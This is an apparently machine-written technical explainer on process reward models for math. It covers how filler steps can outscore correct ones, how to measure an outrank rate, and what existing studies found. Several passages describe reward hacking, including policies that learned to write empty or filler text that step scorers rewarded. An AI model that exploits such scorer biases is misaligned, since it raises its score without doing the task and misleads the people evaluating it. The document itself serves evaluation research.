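# Filler steps that outscore correct ones in process reward models: measurement, causes and fixes

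## How step scorers are built and used

A process reward model (PRM), or step scorer, is a machine-learning model that scores each step of a written solution, given the problem and the steps before it. Researchers built the first PRMs for mathematics, where a language model writes out its reasoning line by line and an early mistake can make the later steps wrong. A PRM can sometimes locate that mistake, which an outcome reward model cannot do because it grades only the final answer. However, a PRM may give a filler step, which adds nothing to the solution, a higher score than a correct step that advances it.

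Take a small problem. A rectangle has a perimeter of 26 cm and is 8 cm long; what is its area? A language model answers in three steps, and a PRM scores each one between 0 and 1 (the scores are invented for illustration):

| Step | Score |
|---|---|
| Length and width add up to half the perimeter, 13 cm. | 0.95 |
| So the width is 13 − 8 = 5 cm. | 0.93 |
| The area is 8 × 5 = 40 cm². | 0.96 |

Suppose we add a fourth step at the start of the solution: "Let's solve this step by step." The sentence contains no mistake, so a high score is reasonable if the score measures only whether a step is wrong. But many systems also use the scores to choose which step to write next, and this sentence adds no information about the rectangle. It should therefore score lower than the half-perimeter step as a way to open the solution. If it gets 0.99 and the half-perimeter step gets 0.95, the scorer has ranked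 a filler step (one that adds no information that helps to solve the problem) above a substantive step (a correct one that establishes something new and useful).

### What a step scorer computes

Write $x$ for the problem and $s_1, \dots, s_K$ for the steps. The prefix of step $i$ is the problem together with the steps already written, $p_i = (x, s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})$. A PRM is a function $r(p_i, s_i)$, usually with values between 0 and 1. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reads the value as the predicted probability that the step is valid given everything before it. With a label $y_i$ of 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one, training minimises the cross-entropy

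$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} \big[\, y_i \log r(p_i, s_i) + (1 - y_i) \log (1 - r(p_i, s_i)) \,\big].$$

The formula is the same whether a label of 1 means "correct", "useful" or "likely to end well", so the meaning of a score depends on where the labels came from.

The older form of PRM, which also takes less compute, is a classifier. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, fine-tuned GPT-4 to predict a single token after the end of each step. The probability of the token for "correct" is the score, and one pass of the model over a whole solution yields all the scores. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, replaced the layer that predicts the next word with a small layer that outputs one number, read at the last token of each step. Both methods need a rule for where a step ends, usually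 a line break or a blank line. So whether "Let's solve this step by step" gets its own score can depend on whether the policy (the language model that writes the solutions) starts a new line after it.

A generative scorer writes a critique and then a verdict, and the probability of the word "correct" in the verdict can serve as the score. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the solution involves cutting a cube from the corner of a block. The critique checks the second step by counting three faces lost and three gained, then accepts it. To train this scorer, Khalifa and colleagues sampled critiques from a reasoning model and kept 1,000 whose verdicts matched human labels, which took about 8,000 step labels. The scorer was up to 8 points better at finding the first wrong step than a classifier trained on 712,000 labels. Prompting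 a model to judge without this training worked poorly. Changing a few words of the instruction could move its result by 3 to 4 points, and many of its critiques ended without a usable verdict.

The critique is optional. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains one scorer that outputs only verdicts and another that writes a rationale before each verdict. A critique can point out that a step does nothing, but probably only if the instructions ask for that. *PRISM* (2026) prompts a model to mark each step +1, 0 or −1 based on its logic, mathematics and consistency with the problem. The announcement about the rectangle meets all three criteria.

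### Where the labels come from

**Human ratings** estimate whether a careful reader finds the step correct and reasonable. The best-known set is PRM800K, which OpenAI released with the paper by Lightman and colleagues: about 800,000 ratings of steps in 75,000 model-written solutions to problems from the MATH benchmark. Raters chose between positive, neutral and negative. A neutral step is appropriate, reasonable, correct and easy to verify. A positive step is all of that and also makes progress towards the solution. The instructions to raters put restatements and bare encouragement in the neutral class, so PRM800K does separate filler from substance, if roughly. (The body of the paper describes neutral differently, as a label for ambiguity that also covers subtly misleading steps and poor but valid suggestions. The class is a mixture.)

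Most of that separation disappears before anyone uses the scores. Lightman and colleagues trained their PRM to predict all three classes, but they counted neutral as positive when they turned its predictions into scores. They also tested counting neutral as negative, using the PRM to choose the best of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems. When solutions were ranked by the product of their step scores, the PRM chose one with a right answer on 78.2% of problems with neutral counted as positive and 77.4% with neutral counted as negative. Ranking by the lowest step score gave 77.6% and 77.8%. The larger of these two differences amounts to four problems. This is weak evidence that the choice is harmless, since the test grades final answers and a filler step seldom changes one. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) removed the distinction before training, by labelling both positive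 and neutral steps in the same data as positive.

OpenAI's raters had already met this problem in the first phase of data collection. Solutions grew one step at a time, each step being a randomly chosen positive candidate, or a neutral one if no candidate was positive. Lightman and colleagues report that solutions often got stuck in "endless sequences of neutral steps" that sounded reasonable but made almost no progress. For the second phase, they generated whole solutions in advance and had raters stop at the first negative step.

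**Monte Carlo labels** need no raters. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. They have a model complete the solution several times from that step (eight rollouts in their experiments) and check the final answers. Suppose five of eight rollouts from the half-perimeter step arrive at 40 cm². The soft label is the share that succeed, 5/8 = 0.625. The hard label is 1, because at least one rollout succeeded. Both labels estimate how likely this particular model is to finish correctly after the step. Zhang and colleagues point out that this makes the trained scorer partly a value model, which predicts future success, although a PRM is supposed to judge the current step. A model can also reach the right answer through wrong steps. Zheng and colleagues had experts read solutions with correct final answers, and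 found an error in 3.5% of the solutions to grade-school problems and 51.8% of the solutions to their hardest, Olympiad-level set.

**Labels from a judge model** are based on a strong language model's verdict on each step. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VersaPRM*, prompted a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to sort steps into GOOD, OK and BAD, adapting OpenAI's scheme. Every step before the first BAD one then gets the label 1, so OK steps are again treated the same as GOOD ones. In a hand check on 30 questions, people agreed with the judge on 83% of the solutions it had passed and 70% of those it had failed. Without the class definitions and the reference answer in the prompt, agreement on passed solutions fell to 7%.

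Keeping the middle class apart might not help much if judges cannot agree on which steps belong in it. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a PRM for systems that search documents before answering. Its labelling model has to decide, among other things, whether a thinking step adds "new useful information", which is nearly the definition of a non-filler step. A frontier model checked the labels. Agreement between the two models, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect), was 0.82 on answer steps, 0.52 on search steps and 0.12 on thinking steps. The last figure is close to chance, though it is rough because thinking steps made up only a tenth of the sample.

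In formal mathematics, a proof checker can label the steps. *LeanPRM* (2026) pairs each sentence of a proof with a line in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs, and labels the sentence by whether that line passes. The label therefore depends as much on the soundness of the translation as on that of the sentence. In one of the paper's examples, a true statement fails because its Lean line refers to a library lemma in a form that the installed library does not accept.

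Zhang and colleagues trained the same kind of PRM on labels from each source. The PRM trained on human labels scored 56.5 at finding the first wrong step, compared with 46.5 for judge labels and 40.1 for Monte Carlo labels, although the human set was less than a third the size of the other two. The order reversed when the PRMs picked the best of eight solutions (64.9% for human labels, 65.3% for judge labels and 65.9% for Monte Carlo labels), but all three did worse than a simple majority vote over the eight answers, which scored 66.2%. The results on finding the first wrong step show a real difference in what the scorers learned, while the close best-of-eight results mostly show that this test doesn't distinguish well between scorers.

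**Progress labels** change the quantity. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, label a step with the change in the chance of success that it brings about:

$$A(p_i, s_i) = Q(p_i, s_i) - V(p_i),$$

where $V(p_i)$ is the chance of a correct final answer from the prefix and $Q(p_i, s_i)$ the chance once the step is in place. If four of eight rollouts succeed from the bare rectangle problem and five of eight after the half-perimeter step, the step earns 0.625 − 0.5 = +0.125. An announcement should earn about zero.

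The rollouts come from a separate model, the prover, whose strength affects the labels. A strong prover succeeds equally often before and after a step that merely restates the question, so that step's label is about zero. Setlur and colleagues present this as a warning, because a prover that can succeed from any step gives good steps labels of about zero too. They also argue against always treating filler as worthless, since a policy might need trivial or repetitive steps to reach an answer.

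*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) uses a coarser version of this label, marking a step as positive if its Monte Carlo score is high enough relative to the prefix's. People checked 450 of these labels and corrected 46.

### What systems do with the scores

In best-of-N, the policy writes N complete solutions, the PRM scores every step, and an aggregation rule combines each solution's step scores into an overall score. The system keeps the solution with the highest overall score. Lightman and colleagues use the product of the step scores, Wang and colleagues use the minimum, and Zeng and colleagues compare the minimum, the mean and the last step's score. How much an extra filler step can help or hurt a solution depends on the rule. A common variant adds up the overall scores of all solutions that share a final answer and picks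 the answer with the largest sum.

Search uses the scores before the solution is finished. In beam search, the policy proposes several next steps for each partial solution, the PRM scores them, and only the best few are kept for the next round. A filler step and a substantive step can therefore compete directly after the same prefix, and the search discards the one that loses. Which steps are kept also depends on what the score measures. In an example from Setlur and colleagues, one candidate lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from a promising position, while another raises it by 0.20 from a poor one. A search that ranks by the chance of success alone keeps the first and discards the second.

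Reinforcement learning trains the policy on the scores. Wang and colleagues gave the policy a reward at the end of every step. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, this raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8% when the reward came only at the end of the solution. On the harder MATH problems, accuracy rose from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3%. But the policy also learns whatever else scores well. *PAPO* (2026) compares a model trained with a process reward with one trained on outcomes alone, on Olympiad problems that both solve. The process-reward model writes out an explicit check of its answer in 47.7% of cases, compared with 22.7% for the outcome-only model, because responses with a check get higher process scores. Such checks are arguably useful, but the same mechanism would teach a policy to write announcements if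 those scored well. That would be reward hacking, which means raising the score without getting better at the task.

As of 2026, most reinforcement learning for mathematics and code uses rewards based on checking the final answer or running the program. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) places learned reward models, rubrics and judges mainly where no such check exists. PRMs are used alongside these methods to rank outputs, guide search and provide denser rewards. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists applications ranging from mathematics and code to robotics and software agents.

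### Benchmarks that ask for the first wrong step

The standard test of a step scorer is ProcessBench, which contains 3,400 model-written solutions to mathematics problems. For each solution, the scorer must identify the earliest step that contains an error or report that there is none. At least three experts had to agree on the location. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) turns scores into an answer by taking the first step that scores below 0.5 as the error; others tune the threshold. The final metric is an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the accuracy on solutions with an error and the accuracy on solutions without one, so a scorer that approves of everything gets a low F1. One PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on the Math-Shepherd data gave the right answer for 95.0% of the error-free solutions in the hardest subset but 4.0% of the flawed ones, for an F1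 of 7.7.

ProcessBench does not test how scorers treat filler. Zheng and colleagues count mathematical, logical and conceptual errors, and missing conditions or justifications that affect the validity of the solution. They do not count redundancy, which some other benchmarks include. The four-step rectangle solution would count as free of errors, and a scorer that gave the announcement 0.99 and each of the real steps 0.55 would get full marks for it at a threshold of 0.5. Filler is also probably a separate step less often in ProcessBench than in ordinary model output. Splitting some of the original solutions at blank lines produced short, incomplete steps, so Zheng and colleagues used a language model to regroup the text into complete pieces of reasoning. An opening line like "Let's solve this step by step" would tend to become part of the next step and not get its own score.

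## Measuring how often filler outranks a correct step

You can measure how often a scorer ranks filler above a substantive step by scoring one of each after the same prefix and counting the pairs in which the filler scores higher. Most of the work is in defining filler and making sure the two steps don't differ in other ways that affect the score.

### Types of filler

The examples below are candidates for the next step in the rectangle problem when the solution already includes the fact that length and width add up to 13 cm.

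| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Restatement of the problem | "We know that the perimeter is 26 cm and the length is 8 cm." |
| Announcement | "Now let's work on the next part." |
| Encouragement | "Good, we are making progress." |
| Repetition of an earlier step | "So the length plus the width equals 13 cm." |
| Truism | "A rectangle has four corners." |
| Needless recheck | "Let's double-check: 26 ÷ 2 is indeed 13." |

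All six sentences are true. Filler in a test set should be true, because if it contained a mistake, the comparison would test error detection.

A simple check for filler is to delete the step and see whether the rest of the solution still follows. *PRMBench* (2025), a benchmark for step scorers, defines redundant steps this way and inserts them between correct ones. The check fails on plans. Take "First find the width, then multiply it by the length." The calculation is just as valid without this sentence, but a policy that has written it may be more likely to do the right calculation next. *Thought Anchors* (2025) measured effects of this kind by resampling a model's reasoning around a sentence and comparing the results. In two open reasoning models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, sentences that make plans or deal with uncertainty changed the outcome more than sentences that compute or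 recall facts. (A large effect isn't necessarily a good one, since a bad plan also changes the outcome.)

Rechecks need similar care. Comparing the final answer with the stated perimeter could catch a mistake, but dividing 26 by 2 a second time is needless. "Opposite sides of a rectangle are equal" explains why the half-perimeter step works, even though it sounds like a truism. "2(8 + w) = 26" counts as substantive because it turns the numbers in the problem into an equation that the policy can solve. It is best to keep doubtful cases like these in a separate group and report their result separately.

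### Two working label schemes

A test needs hundreds of labelled steps, so it helps to start from definitions others have already tried. The GOOD, OK and BAD classes of Zeng and colleagues are one option. *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses five labels to reward a policy for useful steps and to evaluate the result. The last column shows how each class could be used in a pair test.

| Scheme | Class | Definition, shortened | Role in a pair |
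|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | GOOD | Correct, easy to verify, fits the context, reasonable direction | Substantive, if it establishes something new |
| | OK | Correct, but redundant or only a small advance | Filler, once small advances are out |
| | BAD | Wrong, hard to verify, off-topic or leading nowhere | None |
| Liu and colleagues | Useful | Advances the solution through an insight or a choice | Substantive |
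| | Mechanical | Correct and new, but only carries out a calculation | Substantive |
| | Redundant | Correct, but restates or re-derives something known | Filler |
| | Reversion | Needlessly doubts or withdraws a correct step | None |
| | Error | Wrong, with no explicit correction | None |

Neither scheme fits the purpose exactly. The OK class includes restatements and "Good job!" as examples, but it also includes steps that make some progress. An irrelevant truism could count as off-topic and be labelled BAD. Although the labelling prompt defines three classes, it has the judge model return only the position of the first BAD step. Identifying the OK steps therefore requires changing the output format and running the labelling again.

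With the five labels, counting every step that isn't labeled "useful" as filler would include necessary steps. "The width is 13 − 8 = 5 cm" and "The area is 8 × 5 = 40 cm²" are both mechanical under the definition, but the rectangle problem can't be solved without them. The judge also applies the labels in a fixed order, from reversion down to useful, and labels a step "useful" if no other label fits. An announcement restates nothing and calculates nothing, so the judge might label it "useful" by default. A sixth label for steps with no mathematical content would prevent this.

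*PRISM* adds a simpler rule to its three criteria: a step gets a 0 if it is correct but trivial or doesn't advance the solution. A judge that follows this rule should give the announcement about the rectangle a 0.

People can agree on these distinctions reasonably well. Liu and colleagues had two experts sort about 1,250 steps from 50 solutions into useful and non-useful. The experts agreed on 90% of the steps (Cohen's kappa 0.79), and the judge model agreed with their consensus on 88% (kappa 0.75). Both kappas are far higher than the 0.12 that *PRO-Step* reported for thinking steps, but the judge had already divided the solutions into steps, and "non-useful" included mechanical steps as well as redundant ones. The study therefore did not measure how reliably anyone can identify the redundant steps, which are the ones that matter here.

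Labelling errors push the measured rate towards 50%. The experts considered 13% of the steps that the judge called non-useful to be useful. If the same share of filler steps in a pair set are mislabelled, and the scorer is equally likely to rank either of two substantive steps higher, a true outrank rate of 20% would be measured as 0.87 × 20% + 0.13 × 50% = 23.9%.

### Building the pairs

The measurement should start with prefixes that contain no errors. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) labels prefixes rather than isolated steps, because any extension of a wrong prefix remains wrong. After a false claim, a correct multiplication and an empty remark both belong to a failed solution, so it isn't clear which one a scorer should prefer.

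For each prefix, the evaluator samples several next steps from the policy, say 16, and labels them. If they include both filler and substantive steps, the evaluator picks one of each at random. These pairs resemble the choices a search will face. Policies write filler on their own. When Liu and colleagues evaluated five Qwen3.5 models, 7% to 12% of the steps were redundant, or two to three per solution. They had instructed the judge to keep repetition and hesitation as separate steps when dividing the text. Without such an instruction, much of the filler would end up inside neighbouring steps, as probably happened in ProcessBench.

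Sampling leaves out prefixes where the policy proposes only filler or only correct steps. Where filler is missing, written examples can supply it, for instance from a list of 20 announcements and a model that paraphrases the problem. Written filler gives control over type and length, but the reward model may score stock phrases differently from the policy's own wording, so it helps to report results for sampled and written filler separately.

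People or a second model should then check, without seeing the scores, that the substantive step is correct and new at that point, and that the filler is true and adds nothing. Researchers should drop pairs on which the checkers disagree and report how many they dropped, since the remaining pairs will be the clearer ones.

Three automatic checks can catch some of the mislabelled steps:

- *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) credits a step only if it raises a model's log-probability of the right answer above the highest level so far. Filler should gain about zero. So may a substantive step that pays off only later, which makes this better at exposing false filler than at confirming real filler.
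- *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) compares each sentence with the most similar earlier one, using an embedding model (a model that turns text into vectors). This finds repetition, but it misses announcements, and it may flag a real step that reuses most of the words of the previous one.
- A progress label should be about zero for filler, but eight rollouts on each side of the step are too few to show this: near a success rate of one half, the standard error of the label is 0.25. With 200 on each side it is 0.05.

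Finally, two versions of the set help show how much length affects the scores. In the unmatched version, the filler keeps its natural length, while in the matched version the two steps have nearly the same number of tokens, within 10% for example. If filler outscores the correct step in 20% of the matched pairs and 45% of the pairs in which it is longer, length accounts for much of the problem. Padding an announcement to match lengths often adds a plan or a definition, so the padded text needs another check to confirm it is still filler. Formulas take many tokens for their size on the page, so token counts should come from the scorer's own tokenizer.

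### The outrank rate and its margin of error

For $n$ pairs, let $p_j$ be the shared prefix, $s_j$ the substantive step and $f_j$ the filler step. The outrank rate is

$$O = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \Big( \mathbf{1}\big[r(p_j, f_j) > r(p_j, s_j)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}\big[r(p_j, f_j) = r(p_j, s_j)\big] \Big),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose that filler scores higher in 62 of 200 pairs and that 10 pairs are tied. The rate is (62 + 5)/200 = 67/200 = 33.5%.

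The ideal outrank rate depends on what the scorer is supposed to measure. A scorer that judged correctness perfectly would give both steps the same top score, so ties alone would put its outrank rate at 50%. A scorer that perfectly estimated the chance of success would score the substantive step higher whenever that step made success more likely. A rate of 33.5% therefore shows that the scores partly reflect progress, though filler still scores higher in about a third of the pairs. A rate well above 50% would show a bias toward filler.

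If the pairs are independent, the standard error is the standard deviation of the 200 results (each 0, ½ or 1) divided by √200, or 3.2 percentage points. The 95% interval is then about 27% to 40%. Narrowing it to ±5 points would take around 320 independent pairs.

Pairs from the same problem usually aren't independent. They share a subject, notation and often much of the prefix, so a scorer that ranks one pair wrongly is likely to rank the others wrongly too. With $m$ pairs per problem and a correlation of $\rho$ between their results, the variance grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. If the 200 pairs come from 40 problems, five from each, and $\rho$ is 0.3, the factor is 2.2 and the interval widens to about 24% to 43%. A bootstrap is easier in practice. It draws whole problems at random with replacement, recomputes the rate, repeats this a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of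 the results.

A repaired scorer should be tested on the same pairs as the original. Suppose the repair fixes 30 pairs in which filler used to win and breaks 12 others. The rate falls by 18/200, or 9 points, from 33.5% to 24.5%. The interval for the difference, computed from the pairs that changed, runs from about 3 to 15 points (again assuming independence). It excludes zero even though the separate intervals for the two rates overlap.

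### Why the two steps must share a prefix

A PRM score depends on both the step and the prefix. If the score estimates the chance of a correct final answer, as in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026), a filler announcement at the start of an easy problem can correctly score higher than an excellent step in a hard one.

Testers who have labelled steps but no pairs often pool all the scores and compute the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. With substantive steps as the positive class, the AUROC is the probability that a random substantive step scores above a random filler step, with ties counted as one half. One minus the AUROC is thus an outrank rate over all possible combinations, including those that mix prefixes. It can be far from the rate on matched pairs, as a small example with invented scores shows:

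| Prefix | Substantive step | Filler step |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Hard problem | 0.60 | 0.55 |

The substantive step scores higher than the filler in both matched pairs, so the outrank rate is 0%. Pooling the two problems gives four pairings of a filler step with a substantive one. In one of them, the filler from the easy problem (0.90) outscores the substantive step from the hard problem (0.60), so one minus the AUROC is 25%.

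Pooling scores across prefixes can also hide a high outrank rate. If filler scores 0.001 above the substantive step after each of 100 prefixes with widely spread scores, the outrank rate is 100%, but one minus the AUROC is only 50.5%, because differences between prefixes decide nearly all of the 10,000 comparisons. A pooled result close to 50% is therefore compatible with almost any outrank rate on matched pairs.

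*EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, shows that a step scorer can do well overall but poorly on a subset of solutions. Its best scorer had a pooled AUROC of 0.825 for telling correct steps from incorrect ones. But in solutions with a correct final answer, three out of four steps that it flagged as wrong were correct.

### What the rate means for search

Suppose the policy proposes one substantive step and three filler steps, and each filler step has a 30% chance of outranking the substantive one. If the three comparisons were independent, the substantive step would rank first about 34% of the time (0.7³ = 0.343).

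The three comparisons are probably not independent, because they all use the same substantive score. If that score is low, the substantive step will probably rank below all three filler steps. For example, if a scorer assigns random numbers, its outrank rate is 50% and the formula gives 0.5³ = 12.5%, but the substantive step scores highest 25% of the time. With a 30% outrank rate, the substantive step comes first about 47% of the time if the four scores are independent draws from normal distributions with the same spread, and 70% of the time if the three filler steps are near copies that always get the same score.

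So 34% is probably too pessimistic, and the pair rate alone isn't enough to determine the real figure. Anyone who plans to use a scorer for search should also record how often filler ranks first among a full set of proposals. A beam search that keeps two of the four candidates is less likely to discard the correct step than one that keeps only the best.

### Verbosity shift and false positives

Two other measures sound similar and can give quite different results. The verbosity shift is the average change in score when the same content is written at greater length,

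$$V = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \big( r(p_j, s_j^{\text{long}}) - r(p_j, s_j) \big).$$

The false positive rate is the share of incorrect steps that the scorer classifies as correct, for instance by scoring them above 0.5. The table gives invented scores from three scorers for possible first steps in the rectangle problem.

| First step | Scorer A | Scorer B | Scorer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The half-perimeter step | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
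| The same step, written at length | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| "Let's solve this step by step." | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| "Length and width add up to 26 cm." (wrong) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

Scorer A ranks filler first, but length doesn't affect its scores and it detects the wrong step. Scorer B's only fault is a verbosity shift of +0.15. Scorer C accepts a wrong step but would pass the other two tests.

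Published claims of "robustness" or "bias" may refer to any of these measures. *CoLD* (2025) is about length, and *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) is about high scores for plausible but incorrect steps. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) tests separately whether scores stay the same when only the style changes and whether they fall when the logic breaks. None of these results can substitute for an outrank rate. The measures do interact, since a scorer with a large verbosity shift will tend to favour long filler, which is why the length-matched pairs are needed.

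### Errors that spoil the measurement

Saturated scores are a common problem. If a scorer gives both steps more than 0.99 in most pairs, tiny differences decide the result, and rounding can erase them. Bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that many models use, has no value between about 0.996 and 1, so 0.9985 and 0.9995 both round to 1. Comparing the raw outputs (logits) at higher precision is safer, as is reporting the share of ties and the share of pairs in which filler wins by a clear margin, such as 0.05. The verdict-only scorer in *ScalePRM* is an extreme case. If a tester uses only its "correct" or "incorrect" verdict, the two steps will tie in nearly every pair, and the measured rate will be about 50% even though the scorer never prefers filler.

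Both steps in a pair occupy the same position in the solution, but that position still affects how often filler outscores the correct step. Announcements are normal at the start of a solution and odd in the middle, so a set made up mostly of opening steps may give a different rate from one drawn from later steps. Step order alone can also change scores. *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) rearranged steps that didn't depend on each other. For the PRM from *Math-Shepherd*, this alone raised the mean step score by more than 10% in 32.8% of solutions. A report should therefore give the rate separately for opening, middle and late steps.

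Formatting can determine which of two otherwise equal steps scores higher. If the substantive step contains typeset formulas and the filler is plain prose, the difference in score may come from the typesetting. Both steps should end with the same punctuation and the step marker used in the scorer's training. Small changes in wording also affect scores. Shihab and colleagues found that putting phrases like "Clearly" before each step raised the mean score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B by more than 10% in 13.9% of solutions.

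Filler can also change the scores of the steps after it, so the outrank rate should use only the candidate step's score, computed with nothing after it. Most classifiers can't use later text anyway, but a generative scorer that takes the whole solution as input can, so the tester has to cut the solution off after the candidate. Filler's effect on later steps should be measured separately by scoring the substantive step directly after the prefix, scoring it again with filler in between, and reporting the average difference.

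Cutting the solution off hides what the filler leads to. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes policies that learned to write responses with no solution steps at all. The PRM still gave the meaningless text high rewards because it scores text without access to what comes after it, so the rewards couldn't reflect that nothing more would follow.

### The nearest published measurements

As of December 2026, no published study appears to report how often filler outranks a correct step after the same prefix. The procedure above combines parts of several related measures. Its formula closely resembles the "selection error" in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026), which is the probability that a flawed verifier scores the worse of two texts higher, with ties counted as one half.

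For step scorers, the work of Shihab and colleagues comes closest to this measurement. They had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write five solutions to each of 1,000 mathematics problems and introduce an error midway through half of the solutions. They then inserted restatements from templates, such as "To summarise the progress so far" followed by a paraphrase of the earlier content. Three annotators checked a sample and rejected 3.6% of the solutions with restatements, so even template filler needs checking. Five PRMs scored the 4,687 solutions that remained after filtering, both with and without the restatements. A solution's score was the mean of its step scores.

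| Scorer | Solutions whose score rose by more than 10% | Correlation between score and correctness, before | Fall in correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 47.6% | 0.434 | 0.089 |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 38.8% | 0.395 | 0.093 |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 22.4% | 0.381 | 0.128 |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM | 11.8% | 0.412 | 0.048 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-8B | 1.9% | 0.100 | −0.059 (a rise) |

It is tempting to read the first column as a set of outrank rates, but the comparison is a different one. Inserting $m$ restatements with an average score of $\bar r_{\text{ins}}$ into a solution of $k$ steps with a mean of $\bar r$ changes the mean by

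$$\frac{m}{k+m}\,(\bar r_{\text{ins}} - \bar r),$$

provided that the original steps keep their scores. The filler thus competes with the average of the whole solution, including any wrong steps. In the rectangle solution, the announcement's 0.99 beats all three real steps (0.95, 0.93 and 0.96), but it raises the mean by only 1.1%, so the solution wouldn't count.

The 10% threshold makes this worse. In the paper's example, which has three real steps and two restatements, the restatements would have to average more than 1.25 times the original mean. Since scores can't exceed 1, a solution of that shape with a mean above 0.8 can never count. The solutions that do count must have had low scores to begin with, and many of them are probably the ones with a deliberate error. The 47.6% figure is good evidence that restatements can raise a weak solution's average, but it is little help in estimating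 how often a restatement outscores a correct step. Its interval of ±4.3 points is also oddly wide. With 1,000 problems, it should be no wider than about ±3.1 points, even if all solutions to the same problem behaved identically.

In the same study, the effect varied greatly with the type of filler. For the Math-Shepherd PRM, restatements lowered the correlation between score and correctness by 0.128, while neutral filler, the control, lowered it by 0.012. A single rate for all filler could therefore hide which type is most harmful.

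Xia, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, measured how well scorers could pick out naturally occurring filler, using 300 solutions from the PRM800K test set, half of which had redundant steps. The Math-Shepherd PRM had an AUROC of 53.0% for redundant steps, where chance is 50%, but 77.2% for incorrect steps in another set. The best scorer that Xia and colleagues trained for the purpose reached 72.2% for redundant steps. These figures are pooled, so the 53.0% doesn't translate into an outrank rate of 47%, but it does suggest that this PRM's score carries very little information about redundancy.

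Researchers still use the scorers from that project. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) uses one to show that its trained policy writes fewer steps that are correct but don't advance the solution. This measures how much filler a policy produces, which can be low because the policy rarely proposes any, even if its scorer would rank filler first whenever it appeared.

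## What tests on existing scorers have found

Most tests of how step scorers treat length or filler reword an existing solution or add steps to it, then measure how the score changes. *CoLD* and *Reward Under Attack* lengthen existing steps. Shihab and colleagues insert restatements as extra steps, and PRMBench inserts redundant steps. In *LUCID*, Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak (2026) instead compare a language model's verdicts on unaltered solutions with human labels.

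| Test | What changes | Score used | Closest measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CoLD* | Steps become longer | Each step's score | Verbosity shift |
| *Reward Under Attack* | Solutions become longer or shorter | Lowest or last step score | Verbosity shift for a whole solution |
| Shihab and colleagues | Restatements become extra steps | Mean step score | Filler against the solution's average |
| PRMBench | Redundant steps appear between correct ones | Verdict on each step | Detection of redundancy |
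| Murugaboopathy and colleagues | Nothing | Yes-or-no verdict on each step | Agreement with human labels |

Only Shihab and colleagues and PRMBench add filler steps, and neither compares the scores of a filler step and a substantive step as alternative continuations of the same prefix. The first two tests in the table do not directly measure how scorers treat filler steps, because a long-winded version of a useful step is still useful.

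### Longer versions of the same step

*CoLD* lengthened steps in two ways. One was to repeat the text, so the second step of the rectangle solution would become "So the width is 13 − 8 = 5 cm. So the width is 13 − 8 = 5 cm." The other was to tell DeepSeek, a large language model, to expand each step slightly without changing its meaning or correcting any mistakes. The number of steps stayed the same, so the repeated text never got its own score. Of 300 rewritten steps checked manually, 95.3% passed.

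This design measures the verbosity shift, and according to the paper, the longer versions consistently scored higher. The size of the effect is unknown because the paper plots scores against step lengths but gives no average change. It also doesn't name the scorer. The plot covers only the steps that DeepSeek rewrote. Repeated steps would have isolated the effect of length better, because rewriting also changes style. In the paper's example, a step that begins "Figure out r" becomes a formal sentence about simplifying an equation.

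In a related experiment, a scorer chose among 16 solutions to each question (eight originals and eight lengthened copies). Each solution's score was its lowest step score. The table gives the average length of the chosen solutions, presumably in tokens, for two policies and two sets of problems.

| Scorer | MetaMath-Mistral-7B, MATH500 | MetaMath-Mistral-7B, GSM-Plus | MuggleMath-13B, MATH500 | MuggleMath-13B, GSM-Plus |
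|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd PRM | 381 | 292 | 332 | 280 |
| PRM trained on PRM800K | 555 | 336 | 411 | 288 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 649 | 292 | 399 | 251 |
| EurusPRM-Stage1 | 324 | 324 | 359 | 301 |

(EurusPRM-Stage1 derives its step scores from a model trained only on labels for whole responses.)

In the first column, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM chose solutions twice as long as those EurusPRM chose from the same candidates. In the last column, its solutions were the shortest of the four scorers'. If the scorers differed mainly in how much they favour length, their ranking by solution length should change less between columns.

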